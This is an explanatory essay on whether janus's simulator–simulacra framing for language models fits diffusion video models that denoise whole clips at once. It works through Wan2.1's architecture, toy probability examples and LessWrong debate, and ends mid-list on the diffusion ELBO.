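# Whether the simulator and simulacra distinction applies to diffusion video models

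## What the distinction says and how a diffusion model makes a video

The simulator and simulacra distinction is a way of describing language models. The simulator is the trained network, a rule that extends a text piece by piece, and the simulacra are the characters and things in the text that the rule generates. It is less clear whether this description fits diffusion video models, which start from noise and clean up all the frames of a clip together rather than making them one after another.

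### The rule and what it generates

The account comes from "Simulators" (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous AI alignment writer janus. The essay is about base language models, which are networks trained only to predict the next piece of text and not yet tuned into assistants. Its working example is GPT-3. Such a network takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During training, an optimiser compares those probabilities with the token that did come next in a human document. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies, so if human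 texts continue in three different ways, the best network divides its probability among all three. janus calls this aim the simulation objective and contrasts it with training for reward, where a system gains by steering towards outcomes that score well.

Prediction by itself yields one token. To produce a page, a program draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats. From "The door" the loop might go to "The door opened", then to "The door opened and", and after some dozens of passes through the same unchanged weights, the text might describe a woman walking in and asking for money. The result is a rollout, a sequence made by repeatedly applying a rule to its own output. A time-evolution rule is anything that takes the state so far and gives the next state, or probabilities for it. For janus, the trained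 network is a time-evolution rule, and the text is its state.

The simulator is the network regarded as a fixed rule. A simulacrum is anything the simulator generates that can stand as a thing in its own right for someone following the text, such as the woman who wants money or the door. Most of the essay is about how to avoid attributing the properties of one to the other. The woman has a plan for getting the money, but the network doesn't, and the same weights could just as well continue the text with a man who throws her out. Both people can be in the scene at once with opposite aims, and both may be gone for good if the next line is "Chapter Two", while the network stays the same.

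janus compares this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every tick a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. Those are all the rules. Yet five live cells in the right arrangement make a glider, a shape that reappears every four ticks one cell further along the diagonal and goes on travelling until it runs into something. The rules mention no glider and no diagonal motion, and they apply just the same to a two-by-two block that sits still forever. In janus's comparison, the transition rules stand to a glider as GPT stands to a piece of text that it puts out.

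When a student fails an exam, people attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics that governed the pen's movement. Janus thinks that saying GPT got a question wrong confuses the network, which plays the role of those laws, with a character it simulates. With the same weights, another prompt may set up a character who answers the question correctly. A poor score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the network can produce under another.

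The comparison is loose in places. The Game of Life is deterministic and its grid is the complete state of its world, whereas a language model is probabilistic and its text is only partial evidence about the situation described. For example, a page about a detective usually doesn't give the colour of her coat, and the model may specify it later or never do so.

The essay's defenders hold to a weak reading of it, in which the state is the text and the network encodes how one state of the text leads to the next. How the network computes this internally is a separate matter. A stronger reading, which claims more than the essay needs, is that a large language model works by running a model of the Earth forward inside itself until somebody types the next word. Critics have objected that this is surely not how it works. One of their examples is a document that gives a hash (a scrambled code that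 is easy to compute from a message and practically impossible to reverse) and then the message behind it. The human author had the message first, so no forward re-enactment that starts from the hash could recover it. This objection is sound against the stronger reading but not the weaker one.

On this weaker reading, "simulator" still describes both what a model is trained for, which is realism or fidelity to the data, and how it runs, which is by moving a state forward through time. A base language model fits both descriptions, so a reader of the essay has little reason to separate them. Diffusion models, which the essay lists only among its borderline cases, give a reason to separate them.

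### From noise to a clip

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. OpenAI's video model Sora made the approach famous through a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which outlines the method but omits the details of the model and its implementation. Alibaba's Wan2.1 is more useful for concrete numbers because its weights and code are public and the Wan Team's *Wan* (2025) describes it at length.

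A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, about five seconds at 16 frames per second, contains about 224 million numbers, far too many to denoise comfortably. A separate network therefore first learns to compress video into a smaller array, the latent video, and to expand it again. Wan's version reduces height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position. The first frame has its own latent frame and each later latent frame represents four ordinary ones, so 81 frames become 21, and the 224 million numbers become just under 5 million.

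Next the model cuts the latent video into patches. In Wan2.1 each patch covers a square of 16 by 16 original pixels and spans one latent frame, which makes 75,600 patches for the clip above. OpenAI calls these pieces "spacetime patches" and uses them like tokens in a language model, as the units that a transformer processes. Most language models are also transformers. An image is a video with one frame, so the same network can train on both.

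Training then proceeds by spoiling good clips. Call the latent version of a real clip $x_1$, and let $x_0$ be an array of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution. The training program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, at $t=1$ it is the clean clip, and at $t=0.3$ it is mostly noise with a faint video underneath. One value of $t$ applies to the whole clip, so every frame is equally noisy. The network receives the mixture, $t$ and an encoding of the clip's caption, and is trained to output the difference $x_1 - x_0$, with squared error as the penalty. The *Wan* report calls this difference the velocity, since it is the direction and rate at which the mixture changes as $t$ grows. Sora's stated target was the clean patches, but the two targets are closely related, because adding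 $(1-t)$ times the velocity to the mixture gives the clean clip.

No network can get this exactly right, because many different clips could lie under the same noise. Under a squared-error penalty the best available answer is the average over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given the mixture and the caption. When there is a lot of noise, that average runs over a great many clips and looks like a blur. When there is little noise, only a few near-identical clips remain in the running and the average is sharp. (Much of the literature works with the score instead, the direction in which a noisy sample should move to become more probable. For noise of this kind the score and the ideal velocity each determine the other, so the choice is one of bookkeeping.)

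To generate a new clip, a program fills the latent grid with random numbers and runs the network on it to obtain a velocity $u$. It then moves the entire grid a short way in that direction and runs the network again on the result:

$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\,u(x_t, c, t)$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt and $\Delta$ is the step size, which is 0.02 with fifty equal steps. The model usually makes tens of passes, each of which revises every patch. The decoder half of the compression network then turns the 21 latent frames back into 81 pictures. In this basic form of the procedure, the only randomness is in the initial noise, so the same noise and prompt give the same clip, whereas a language model samples at random for each token.

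This is whole-clip diffusion, and not merely diffusion applied to video, because of its attention pattern. Attention is the operation that lets one patch or token in a transformer draw on others. A GPT-style language model has a causal mask, which blocks each token from drawing on later tokens. Wan2.1's denoising network has no such mask, so a patch in the first latent frame can draw on the last frame, and vice versa, at every layer and in every pass.

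A language model can store its intermediate results for all earlier tokens and reuse them, because later tokens don't change them. *WaveAlign* (2026), a paper on speeding up long-video generation, explains that a video diffusion transformer must recompute the full attention at each pass because the intermediate results for every patch change. Every part of the clip remains subject to change until the last pass. With the smaller Wan2.1 model (1.3 billion parameters), generating an 81-frame clip at 720 by 1280 takes more than five minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

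The *Wan* report describes Wan2.1's compression network as causal, which means that later frames do not influence earlier ones in that network. The decoder turns latent frames into pictures in viewing order, a few at a time, but it starts only after the denoising network has finished the latent content of the whole clip.

Sora's public demonstrations included an example of generating video out of viewing order. OpenAI took a segment of a generated video and had the model extend it backwards in three different ways, so the three videos start differently but end the same way. A base language model can't directly extend text backwards, because its loop only adds text at the end.

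The title of OpenAI's Sora report uses "simulators" in a different sense from janus's. OpenAI meant that video models might come to reproduce the behaviour of the physical world. As evidence, it offered scenes that kept their three-dimensional shape as the camera moved and people who often persisted after passing behind an obstacle. Sometimes a painter's strokes also stayed on the canvas, or a bitten burger kept its bite marks. OpenAI acknowledged that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that objects could appear spontaneously. This evidence concerns how accurately a model imitates the world. The distinction janus draws concerns the relation between a rule and the things it generates, so it would hold even for a language model that wrote nonsense about glass. A video model could also reproduce physics very well and still not be a simulator in janus's sense, if that sense requires moving a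 state forward through time.

OpenAI's description of Sora shows why the distinction might be useful for video. OpenAI says that Sora can control the player in Minecraft, a block-building video game, "with a basic policy" while also rendering the game's world. The player in the clip acts as if following a policy, but the network generated the player, the blocks and the sky by the same procedure. If janus's terms apply here at all, saying that the network controls the player attributes to the simulator a policy that seems to belong to one simulacrum.

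### Clip time and denoising steps

An autoregressive model generates its output in order, conditioning each piece on the pieces already made. If we ignore compression, it might generate a 16-frame clip of a ball rolling across a table one frame at a time. It first generates frame 1, perhaps with the ball at the left edge, and then frame 2 given frame 1. After six rounds, it has six finished frames and nothing of the other ten. If the ball is to hit a cup in frame 12, that collision is not yet in the output, though the earlier frames may make it likely.

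After its first pass, a diffusion model has a blurred guess at all 16 frames. Suppose the prompt mentions a ball crossing a table but gives no direction. Half of the plausible clips then run left to right and half the other way, so their average shows a faint ball at each edge in frames 1 and 16. The middle frames are clearer, because around frame 8 the ball is near the centre whichever way it rolls. (This is idealised, since the particular noise tilts the guess from the start and real prompts allow for balls of many colours and speeds.) Attention ties the frames to each other, so over the following passes one of the two faint balls in frame 1 fades while the one at the same edge in frame 16 strengthens, with neither change coming first.

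A diffusion video model therefore has two orderings, where a language model has one. The first is clip time, the order in which a viewer sees the frames. The second is the order of the denoising steps, each of which makes the whole noisy clip somewhat cleaner. The two are easy to confuse because papers routinely call $t$ the "timestep". In the formulas above, $t=0.5$ refers to a half-cleaned clip, not to the clip's midpoint, frame 8, which exists at every value of $t$ from 0 to 1.

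A story can tell events out of order, but a language model produces tokens in the order they appear on the page, so janus can describe a state evolving under a rule without specifying which order is meant. Whole-clip diffusion has two orders, the denoising steps and the time within the clip, so the description has to specify one. Denoising repeatedly applies a fixed rule to its own output, which exactly meets the definition of a rollout. However, its successive states are increasingly clean versions of the whole clip, and the ball does not travel from one state to the next. The ball travels across the frames of the clip, but the sampling procedure never applies a rule that takes one frame to the next.

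### Which current models work this way

Sora has been discontinued, but its design is still in use. Pinggy (2026), in an October guide to video tools, lists the shutdown of Sora's API, the interface through which other software could use it, among the summer's changes. *WaveAlign* describes diffusion transformers as the dominant architecture for video generation, and full, non-causal attention over the entire sequence as a feature that the popular ones share.

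That statement describes the field and does not settle the case of any particular model. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese comparison test, reported that on 5 November 2026 Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both video lists at Arena, a site that ranks models by blind votes between pairs of outputs. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth in the week to 15 November. Such rankings measure which clips people prefer, and a clip does not show the order in which a model made it.

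The investment firm Activant Capital classifies video models by method and lists Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling, ByteDance's Seedance and Runway's Gen-4.5 as diffusion models. Its clearest example of an autoregressive model is xAI's Grok Imagine, which it says predicts visual tokens in sequence. An investor's note is weak evidence for a claim about architecture, and the word "diffusion" is too broad for this purpose, since some diffusion systems denoise a few frames at a time and then move on to the next few. Google has also since made Gemini Omni Flash its default video model, so Veo's label can't be assumed to apply to the current leader.

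Slightly more information is available about Seedance 2.0. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it generates successive shots and cuts in a single pass, without assembling separate clips, and produces the sound at the same time. This fits whole-clip diffusion well but doesn't confirm it, because a system that generated the shots in blocks within one run would also match the description.

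Whole-clip diffusion is therefore a reasonable guess at best for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0. Their methods are unconfirmed but not necessarily secret, because a leaderboard may omit an architecture that the developer has disclosed. The Wan family name is also weak evidence about Wan 3.0, because developers can change the generation procedure between versions.

Open models are easier to check because anyone can inspect how the released network runs. Proprietary models took the first seven places in Arena's *text to video* ranking, and MiniMax H3, whose weights are public, came eighth. H3 also led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Wan2.1 is now well behind these systems in quality, but it is still the better example for this question because its developers state that its attention is non-causal and give the training objective in full.

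## What the original account implies about diffusion models

In *Simulators*, janus defines "simulator" in two ways, and a model such as Wan2.1 fits the first better than the second. In the summary, the term covers any model trained to predict parts of its own data. janus calls this category "invariant to architecture or data type" and names pixels and game states alongside natural language, so a network trained on video is a simulator whatever order it works in. Later, janus calls the simulator a "time-invariant law" that governs how all simulacra evolve. Such a law applies unchanged at each step, but whole-clip diffusion never steps from one frame to the next.

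janus knew that the word had two sides. To see whether the name conveyed its meaning, janus gave GPT a list of definitions for agents, oracles and other types of AI and let it write the entry for simulators. The entry described a system optimised for realism and nothing else. janus remarked that this mostly covers what a simulator is for, whereas its structure has to do with evolution in time, and pointed to Wikipedia's definition of a simulation, which includes both.

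### Three tests

The essay gives three tests, and a model can pass one while failing another. A model passes the objective test if training pushes it to match the probabilities of its data. It passes the time-evolution test if it naturally produces rollouts, and the non-identity test if it isn't any of the things it generates.

janus derives time evolution from the objective. GPT's predictions can drive a rollout because its input and output are the same sort of thing, so every answer makes a new question. janus contrasts this with supervised learning, where a network might take in a photograph and put out the label "cat", and there is nothing more to do.

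Text-to-video generation is more like the example of the photograph and its label. The model turns a caption into a clip, and the clip can't serve as the next caption. If the model accepts conditioning frames, a program can start a new clip from the end of the old one. But each step of that rollout is a whole clip, and the model still generates the frames within it together.

### The table of quasi-simulators

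In an appendix, the "Table of quasi-simulators", janus compares ten systems on six properties, all of which GPT has. Three of the properties correspond to the tests above. The others are self-supervision (the training targets come from the data and not from human labels), stochasticity (the model gives probabilities) and being evidential (the model treats its input as partial evidence about a situation). Seven of the ten rows are enough here:

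| System | Self-supervised | Converges to simulation objective | Generates rollouts | Not identical to its simulacra | Stochastic | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BERT | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaviour cloning | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| GANs | yes | ? | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Diffusion | yes | ? | – | yes | yes | yes |
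| Game of Life | – | n/a | yes | yes | – | – |
| SimCity | – | n/a | yes | yes | yes | – |

For janus, then, diffusion passes the non-identity test, fails the time-evolution test and might or might not pass the objective test.

janus doesn't explain the blank under rollouts, and it is a little surprising, since the denoising loop meets the general definition of a rollout. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview on the investment firm's site, a speaker likewise treats diffusion as iterative modelling, only of a different kind from token-by-token generation. The blank probably reflects what diffusion meant to most people in 2022, which was still pictures. (DALL-E 2, a diffusion model, made the essay's own illustration.) A still picture has no time axis, so the denoising steps were the only candidate for a rollout, and janus evidently didn't count them. This is thin evidence,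 but it tells against passing video models on the time-evolution test merely because they denoise in steps.

The question mark is harder to explain. janus does explain the doubt about GANs (generative adversarial networks). In a GAN, the generator never receives real data and learns only from whether a second network can tell its output from the real thing. The generator can therefore do well by avoiding whatever it draws badly, and janus mentions one that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. A diffusion model can't avoid hands this way, because its training penalises errors on real clips, including clips that show hands. By janus's reasoning, diffusion should be closer to GPT than to GANs on the objective test, so I expect the same question mark to matter less for diffusion.

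The doubt might also come from janus's description of the property as faithfully modelling the "transition probabilities" of the training data, since a still picture has no transitions. But janus can't have required a forward direction for the objective test, because BERT fully passes it. BERT is a Google language model that fills in missing words from the text on both sides, so its predictions don't run from earlier to later either.

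Behaviour cloning shows that a system can fail the non-identity test. In its traditional form, a network learns to copy one demonstrator, such as a particular pilot, so the two correspond one to one. A video model has no such counterpart. The same Wan2.1 weights can generate both a judge and the burglar she is sentencing in one clip, and this is true whatever order the frames take shape in. This doesn't settle whether the judge is a simulacrum in the full sense, because janus also describes simulacra as things that evolve under the rule.

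The table does not settle whether diffusion models are simulators. SimCity produces rollouts even though it has no training objective, while BERT has the objective but doesn't produce rollouts, and janus says the category has fuzzy boundaries. Some of the marks are also imprecise. For example, the table lists diffusion as stochastic, although the basic procedure has no randomness after the initial noise.

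### The strict simulation objective

janus also gives a strict version of the objective, which excludes GANs. It covers only models whose training uses a proper scoring rule to reduce the error of single-step predictions. A scoring rule is proper if the best score, on average, comes from giving the true probabilities. GPT's logarithmic penalty is an example. Suppose that after "The door" the next word is "opened" 70% of the time and "closed" otherwise. If the model gives "opened" a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

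$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This comes to about 0.61 at $q=0.7$, 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and 0.76 at $q=0.9$. Any departure from 0.7 costs something, in either direction.

The denoising network doesn't output probabilities that could be scored. Suppose a noisy clip could have come from various clean clips, and one pixel is white (1) in 70% of them and black (0) in the rest. The squared-error penalty is lowest if the network outputs 0.7, a light grey, but the same output would be best if the pixel were that grey in every possible clip. A single output therefore doesn't show whether the pixel is sometimes white or always grey, whereas GPT's output for a single token gives a probability for every possible token. The outputs at all noise levels together contain much more information, and whether the probabilities of the data can be recovered from them is a question for probability theory.

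"Single-step" also fits diffusion models badly. In janus's account, the model should match the transition rule that produced the training data, and for a video of a rolling ball, that rule concerns balls, tables and cameras. Each training example for a diffusion model does involve just one step, but that step goes from a noisy mixture to an output, and the training program added the noise after the footage was made.

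One could treat the entire clip as a single token. A model that gave a probability for every possible clip and was trained with log loss would then meet the strict definition. But its rollouts would be only one step long, so little would remain of the idea of a law that governs how each state leads to the next.

janus's comparison with physics offers a better link. With unlimited examples of how things turned out from every starting state, janus argues, one could find the laws of physics by counting. The laws then contain, in some sense, the same information as the endless list of examples, in a much shorter form. A clip is an example of this kind, if a partial one, since it leaves out whatever the camera didn't see. So a perfect model of whole clips might hold much of the information in a frame-by-frame rule without ever applying such a rule. That would help with the objective test and leave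 the time-evolution test where it was.

Much of what janus wanted from the training objective doesn't depend on time evolution. GPT generates no rollouts during training. It predicts the next token of a text somebody else wrote, and the optimiser scores only that prediction, not its consequences, so training doesn't directly reward GPT for steering towards texts that are easier to predict. The same is true of a diffusion model's basic training, during which it never produces a finished clip. The model receives a noisy mixture it had no part in making, and the optimiser scores one output. Later tuning on human ratings of the model's clips does take consequences into account, but so does the equivalent tuning of language models.

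*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* raises a difficulty with the simulator account of GPT itself. Good single-step predictions guarantee faithful rollouts only if the model is perfect, and no real model is. For example, training documents might open with a large number followed by its prime factors, which are hard to find but easy to check. The factors are always right in training, but the model may get them wrong when it generates such a document. If it can detect the error, it is in a situation that never came up in training. Nothing in its training constrains what it writes next, which could be very far from anything in the data.

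Diffusion models have a similar gap between training and use, but it arises across denoising passes. In training, the input is always a real clip mixed with noise. In generation, the input after the first pass is an array that the network helped to make, including its mistakes. However, generating the whole clip together has an advantage, at least in principle, in cases like the prime factors. For example, when a clip of breaking glass is played backwards, shards fly together into a tumbler. A model that works frame by frame has to generate shards that fit together before it has generated the tumbler, whereas a model that refines all frames together can adjust the shards and the tumbler to each other.

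### What the word "simulator" asserts

Commenters on *Simulators* argued at length about whether the essay makes a claim about how GPT works. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the core thesis is wrong. To him, a simulator predicts what a system will do by learning how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that knowledge repeatedly until it reaches the moment in question. He would be surprised if GPT worked like this internally. When another commenter suggested that "prediction objective" would do just as well as "simulation objective", Habryka listed sentences from the essay that he thinks make sense only if something steps forward through time, including the "generates rollouts" entry from the table.

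Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied with the weaker reading, in which the simulation is the sampling of text and not something inside GPT. Joe Collman agreed, describing a single step as the addition of one token. Whatever happens inside GPT to produce that token defines the physics of the simulation, and the essay contains almost nothing about it. Collman worried that the phrase "GPT is a simulator" suggests knowledge of what GPT fundamentally is, and preferred something like "GPT currently produces simulations".

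Habryka answered that this makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Nearly any system that feeds its output back in would count, including AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible positions before it moves. Steiner replied that the training objective makes the difference. A model trained on prediction will continue in the style of whatever it is given. AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, would not continue like Carlsen, because its training rewarded strong moves rather than likely ones.

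The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended the essay as a way to predict what a base model will write. On this view, the model continues a text as the real-world process that most likely produced it would. Shah called this literally false but a good first approximation. Habryka objected that it only restates the training task. He had also seen people draw bad conclusions from the essay, such as that language models could never exceed human performance because they only simulate humans. Shah agreed that claims about mechanism based on the essay alone would be overconfident, but didn't recall any in it.

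By the end, Steiner, Collman and Habryka disagreed less about GPT than about what readers had taken from the essay. Steiner and Collman seem right about what janus meant, since the essay describes a network and a sampling loop and offers no evidence about the computation inside the network. Habryka's complaint that the simulator label applies too easily still matters for diffusion, because the denoising loop also feeds its output back in.

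### Applying the readings to a clip

On Habryka's reading, whether a video model is a simulator depends very little on the order in which it generates frames. It depends on whether the network works out frame 12 by carrying the scene forward from frame 1. A model that outputs frames in order might not do this, and a model that generates the whole clip at once might do something like it within a single pass, as information moves from layer to layer. Only evidence about the inside of the network could show whether a model is a simulator. On this reading, GPT's status is as uncertain as that of diffusion models.

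Habryka's definition also allows for stepping along "some other time-like dimension", but denoising steps don't seem to fit. In his account, a simulator's steps advance the system being predicted, and a partly denoised clip of a rolling ball isn't an earlier stage of the ball's motion.

Steiner's reading requires a state and a rule that leads from one state to the next. If the state is the noisy clip, the denoising loop easily meets this requirement. However, the velocity depends on the noise level $t$ as well as the clip, so the law is time-invariant only if $t$ is part of the state. If the state is the frames so far, whole-clip diffusion has no such rule. Steiner's Carlsen example applies more readily to video models. Given conditioning frames from a shaky phone recording, a video model trained on prediction should fill in the rest as shaky phone footage, regardless of the order in which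 it does so.

Shah's rule of thumb applies best to diffusion models, because the word "next" isn't essential to it. Suppose the only conditioning frame is the last one, and it shows milk spreading across a table beside a fallen cup. The most likely process behind that frame is that somebody knocked the cup over, so the earlier frames should show the cup upright and then a hand or an elbow. This prediction is about the model's output and doesn't depend on the order in which the model generates it. Collman's wording also applies. A clip of milk spilling imitates a process over time, so a diffusion model can produce simulations in that sense, even if it isn't a law that moves them forward.

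The defenders' readings of the essay amount to much the same thing for GPT, but they differ for video models that generate the frames together. Generating frames this way does little to undermine the essay's forecasts, but it does more to undermine the picture of a law acting on a state.

janus seems not to have returned to the diffusion row. In a later review of the essay, janus listed work that remained to be done, including how the nature of simulators changes with training methods and architectures other than next-token prediction by transformers. The *preface to simulacra and simulators*, which introduces a collection of janus's work, keeps to language models and describes them as predicting how the writing of a text might have "unfolded forward in time".

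The preface also describes Loom, an interface by janus that generates several continuations of a prompt and lets the user move between them like branches. All branches from a fork share the text before it. In whole-clip diffusion, two clips made from the same caption but different noise can differ even in their first frame. To give them the same opening, the user has to supply it as conditioning frames.

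## What a probability model of whole clips contains

janus argued that unlimited examples of how things turn out contain the same information as the laws behind them. For video, probability theory makes this precise. A model of whole clips defines a joint distribution, which is a probability for every possible sequence of frames. Writing $f_1$ for the first frame, $f_2$ for the second and so on, any joint distribution splits into next-frame probabilities:

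$$p(f_1,f_2,\dots,f_n)=p(f_1)\,p(f_2\mid f_1)\,p(f_3\mid f_1,f_2)\cdots p(f_n\mid f_1,\dots,f_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds wherever the clips came from and however the model generates them. If two models give the same probability to every clip, they also give the same probabilities for the next frame after any opening that can occur, even if one makes frames in order and the other makes them all at once. A model that gives every clip its correct probability therefore also determines the correct probabilities for the next frame.

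### A clip with three frames

Suppose a frame can be in only two states, A and B, like a lamp that is off or on. The first frame is A or B with even odds, and each later frame repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The clips that begin with A then have these probabilities:

| Clip | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| AAB | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.045 |
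| ABA | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.005 |
| ABB | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.045 |

The clips that begin with B are mirror images with the same probabilities, which brings the total to 1.

Someone who has only the eight probabilities can work out the rule from them. Clips that begin with AA add up to 0.45 and clips that begin with A add up to 0.5, so A follows A with probability 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. After AA, the third frame is A with probability 0.405/0.45, which is also 0.9. After AB, the third frame is B with probability 0.045/0.05, again 0.9. These calculations recover the rule and show that it is the same at both steps and that the third frame depends only on the second.

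The joint distribution given by the eight probabilities determines a backward rule as well as a forward one, because the chain rule works equally well from the last frame to the first. Summing the probabilities differently shows that the frame before an A is also an A with probability 0.9, so the lamp's backward rule is identical to its forward rule. The two rules are very different for a breaking glass, since the shards come together under the backward rule. GPT's joint distribution over texts likewise determines a rule for guessing the previous token, although GPT's loop never uses it.

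A program could, in principle, use a whole-clip model to produce a clip one frame at a time. It would supply frame 1 as a conditioning frame, generate the rest of the clip, keep frame 2 and discard the later frames. Then it would supply frames 1 and 2 and repeat. If the model handles conditioning frames perfectly, the result is a rollout in clip time, with the same probabilities as clips made in one go. This would be wasteful, because getting from the first to the last of the 21 latent frames in one of Wan2.1's 81-frame clips would take 20 full generations.

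### Fixing the ending

Suppose the first frame must be A and the last must be B. Only AAB and ABB are left, at 0.045 each, so the middle frame is A or B with equal probability. The forward rule gives A a 90% chance if only the first frame is known. There is no contradiction, because staying and then switching (0.9 × 0.1) is exactly as probable as switching and then staying (0.1 × 0.9). In general, if the third frame depends only on the second,

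$$p(f_2\mid f_1,f_3)\;\propto\;p(f_2\mid f_1)\,p(f_3\mid f_2)$$

The first factor is the forward rule, and the second measures how likely each candidate for the middle frame is to lead to the required ending. If the last frame must be A instead, the middle frame is A with probability 0.405/0.410, or nearly 99%.

The forward rule can produce the same result if we sample from it repeatedly and keep only the clips that end in B. Starting from A, it reaches B at the third frame 18% of the time, and half of those clips have A in the middle. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, a partly speculative blog post, describes conditioning in general as this kind of filter, where a program could run a model in a loop and return the first sample that passes a test. But if the test is an exact match with a given final frame, which has millions of pixel values, the loop will practically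 never end. A whole-clip model that accepts conditioning frames at both ends doesn't need the loop, because its attention lets the final frame influence the middle from the first pass. For example, Sora generated three different openings for the same ending.

A fixed ending also changes how the clip looks to someone watching it in order. If a five-frame clip of the lamp must start at A (off) and end at B (on), the chance of a switch at the second frame is about 26%, compared with 10% under the ordinary rule. If the lamp is still off, the chance rises to 34% at the third frame, 50% at the fourth and 100% at the fifth. A viewer who didn't know about the condition might conclude that the lamp follows a law that changes over time and favours being on. The law that janus calls time-invariant is still one factor in the clip's probability, but the fixed ending adds another.

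A prompt can fix a clip's ending without any conditioning frames. If the prompt is "a waiter drops a tray of glasses", the first frame is more likely to show an unsteady tray. Similarly, asking a language model for a story in which the butler did it can affect the first sentence. But if the language model writes that the butler was in another country, it can't change that text and has to account for it later in the story, whereas a diffusion model can still change the opening during denoising.

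Physics has a similar pair of formulations. In an initial-value problem, a physicist knows the state of a system at the start and calculates its later states. In a boundary-value problem, some of the information is about the end. For example, if somebody throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later, gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared fixes the launch speed at 9.8 metres per second and the peak at 4.9 metres above the hand. A physicist who started from the launch speed would get the same path. The principle of stationary action states the law of motion itself as a condition on the whole path between two fixed endpoints. For a thrown ball, it is equivalent to Newton's laws.

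Nobody takes this principle to mean that the ball's landing point affects its earlier flight. Similarly, a model can work out all the frames together without this showing that the events in the clip lack dynamics. But the two formulations only have to allow the same paths, and the computations that find those paths can differ. janus's time-evolution test concerns how the model generates, so the parallel with physics doesn't make a whole-clip model pass it.

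### What the chain rule leaves open

A distribution can fix a rule that the process generating it never runs. For example, the joint distribution of documents that give a hash and then the message behind it fixes a rule for getting from the hash to the message, but nobody can run that rule in practice. For video, the next-frame probabilities come from adding up all the ways the clip could continue, and a denoising network may or may not compute anything equivalent. (A proof about serial computation bears on which rules denoising could carry out at all.)

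The chain rule also doesn't require the next-frame rule to be the same at every frame. If the lamp repeats its state with probability 0.9 at the second frame and 0.5 at the third, the eight probabilities still add up to 1 and the chain rule still holds. GPT applies the same weights at every position because of its design. Physics is the same throughout a piece of footage, which favors a roughly constant rule in a good video model. But the effects of editing can differ from frame to frame, so a model trained on clips that usually end just after the action might learn that things come to rest near the last frame.

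The three-frame distribution also doesn't specify a fourth frame. The natural continuation, which uses 0.9 again, assumes that the rule stays the same and that only the latest frame matters. A four-frame distribution in which the lamp is always on in the fourth frame would match the original equally well on the first three. A language model's context is also limited, but its loop can drop the oldest text and continue.

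Real models are also imperfect, and a small error in the joint distribution can be a large error in the rule. Suppose a model gives AAA a probability of 0.400 instead of 0.405 and ABA 0.010 instead of 0.005. Each probability is off by only half a percentage point, but the chance of returning to A after AB rises from 10% to about 18%. A model that is very accurate on common clips could be badly wrong about what follows an unusual event. This also applies to GPT, because training it to reduce average error puts little weight on what follows rare openings.

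### Denoising loss and likelihood

The argument so far assumes that training pushes the model towards the true joint distribution, as janus's objective test requires. GPT's training does this directly, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalties for a text's individual tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the whole text's probability. By the chain rule, a log penalty on a whole clip would likewise equal the sum of the log penalties on each frame given the earlier ones. If diffusion training minimised that penalty, it would have the same aim as next-frame prediction, even though it never predicts a next frame.

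Diffusion training minimises squared error, so a light grey output for a pixel could mean that the pixel is probably white or that it is certainly light grey. Comparing the outputs for many noisy inputs resolves the ambiguity, because the way the estimate changes with the input reveals the spread of possible values. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in 70% of clips and black (0) in the rest, and the network sees a mixture of half pixel and half noise. If the mixture's value is 0.9, the best estimate of the clean pixel is about 0.90, and if it is −0.4, the best estimate is about 0.39. For a pixel that is always 0.7, the best estimate is 0.7 in both cases.

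Denoising score matching makes this possible for whole clips. The network must learn the score, the direction in which a noisy clip becomes more probable, but computing the score directly would require knowing the distribution of all clips. During training, the program has the clean clip to which it added noise, so it can easily compute the direction back towards that clip. A network trained with squared error on many such directions learns their average, which is the score. Kingma and Gao (2023) explain in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* that a network with the exact score at every noise level could exactly reverse the noising process. It would then turn pure noise into clips with the same probabilities as in the training data.

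An exact score is out of reach, so it also matters what an imperfect network is trying to minimise. The probability that a diffusion model gives to a clip is a sum over all the noisy paths that could lead to it, far too many to add up. Researchers work with the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that is never greater than the logarithm of that probability. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) splits it into three parts:

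- how well the model recovers the clean data from the least noisy version
- how closely the noisiest version matches the pure noise that generation starts from
- how closely each denoising step matches the best step available to someone who knows the clean data

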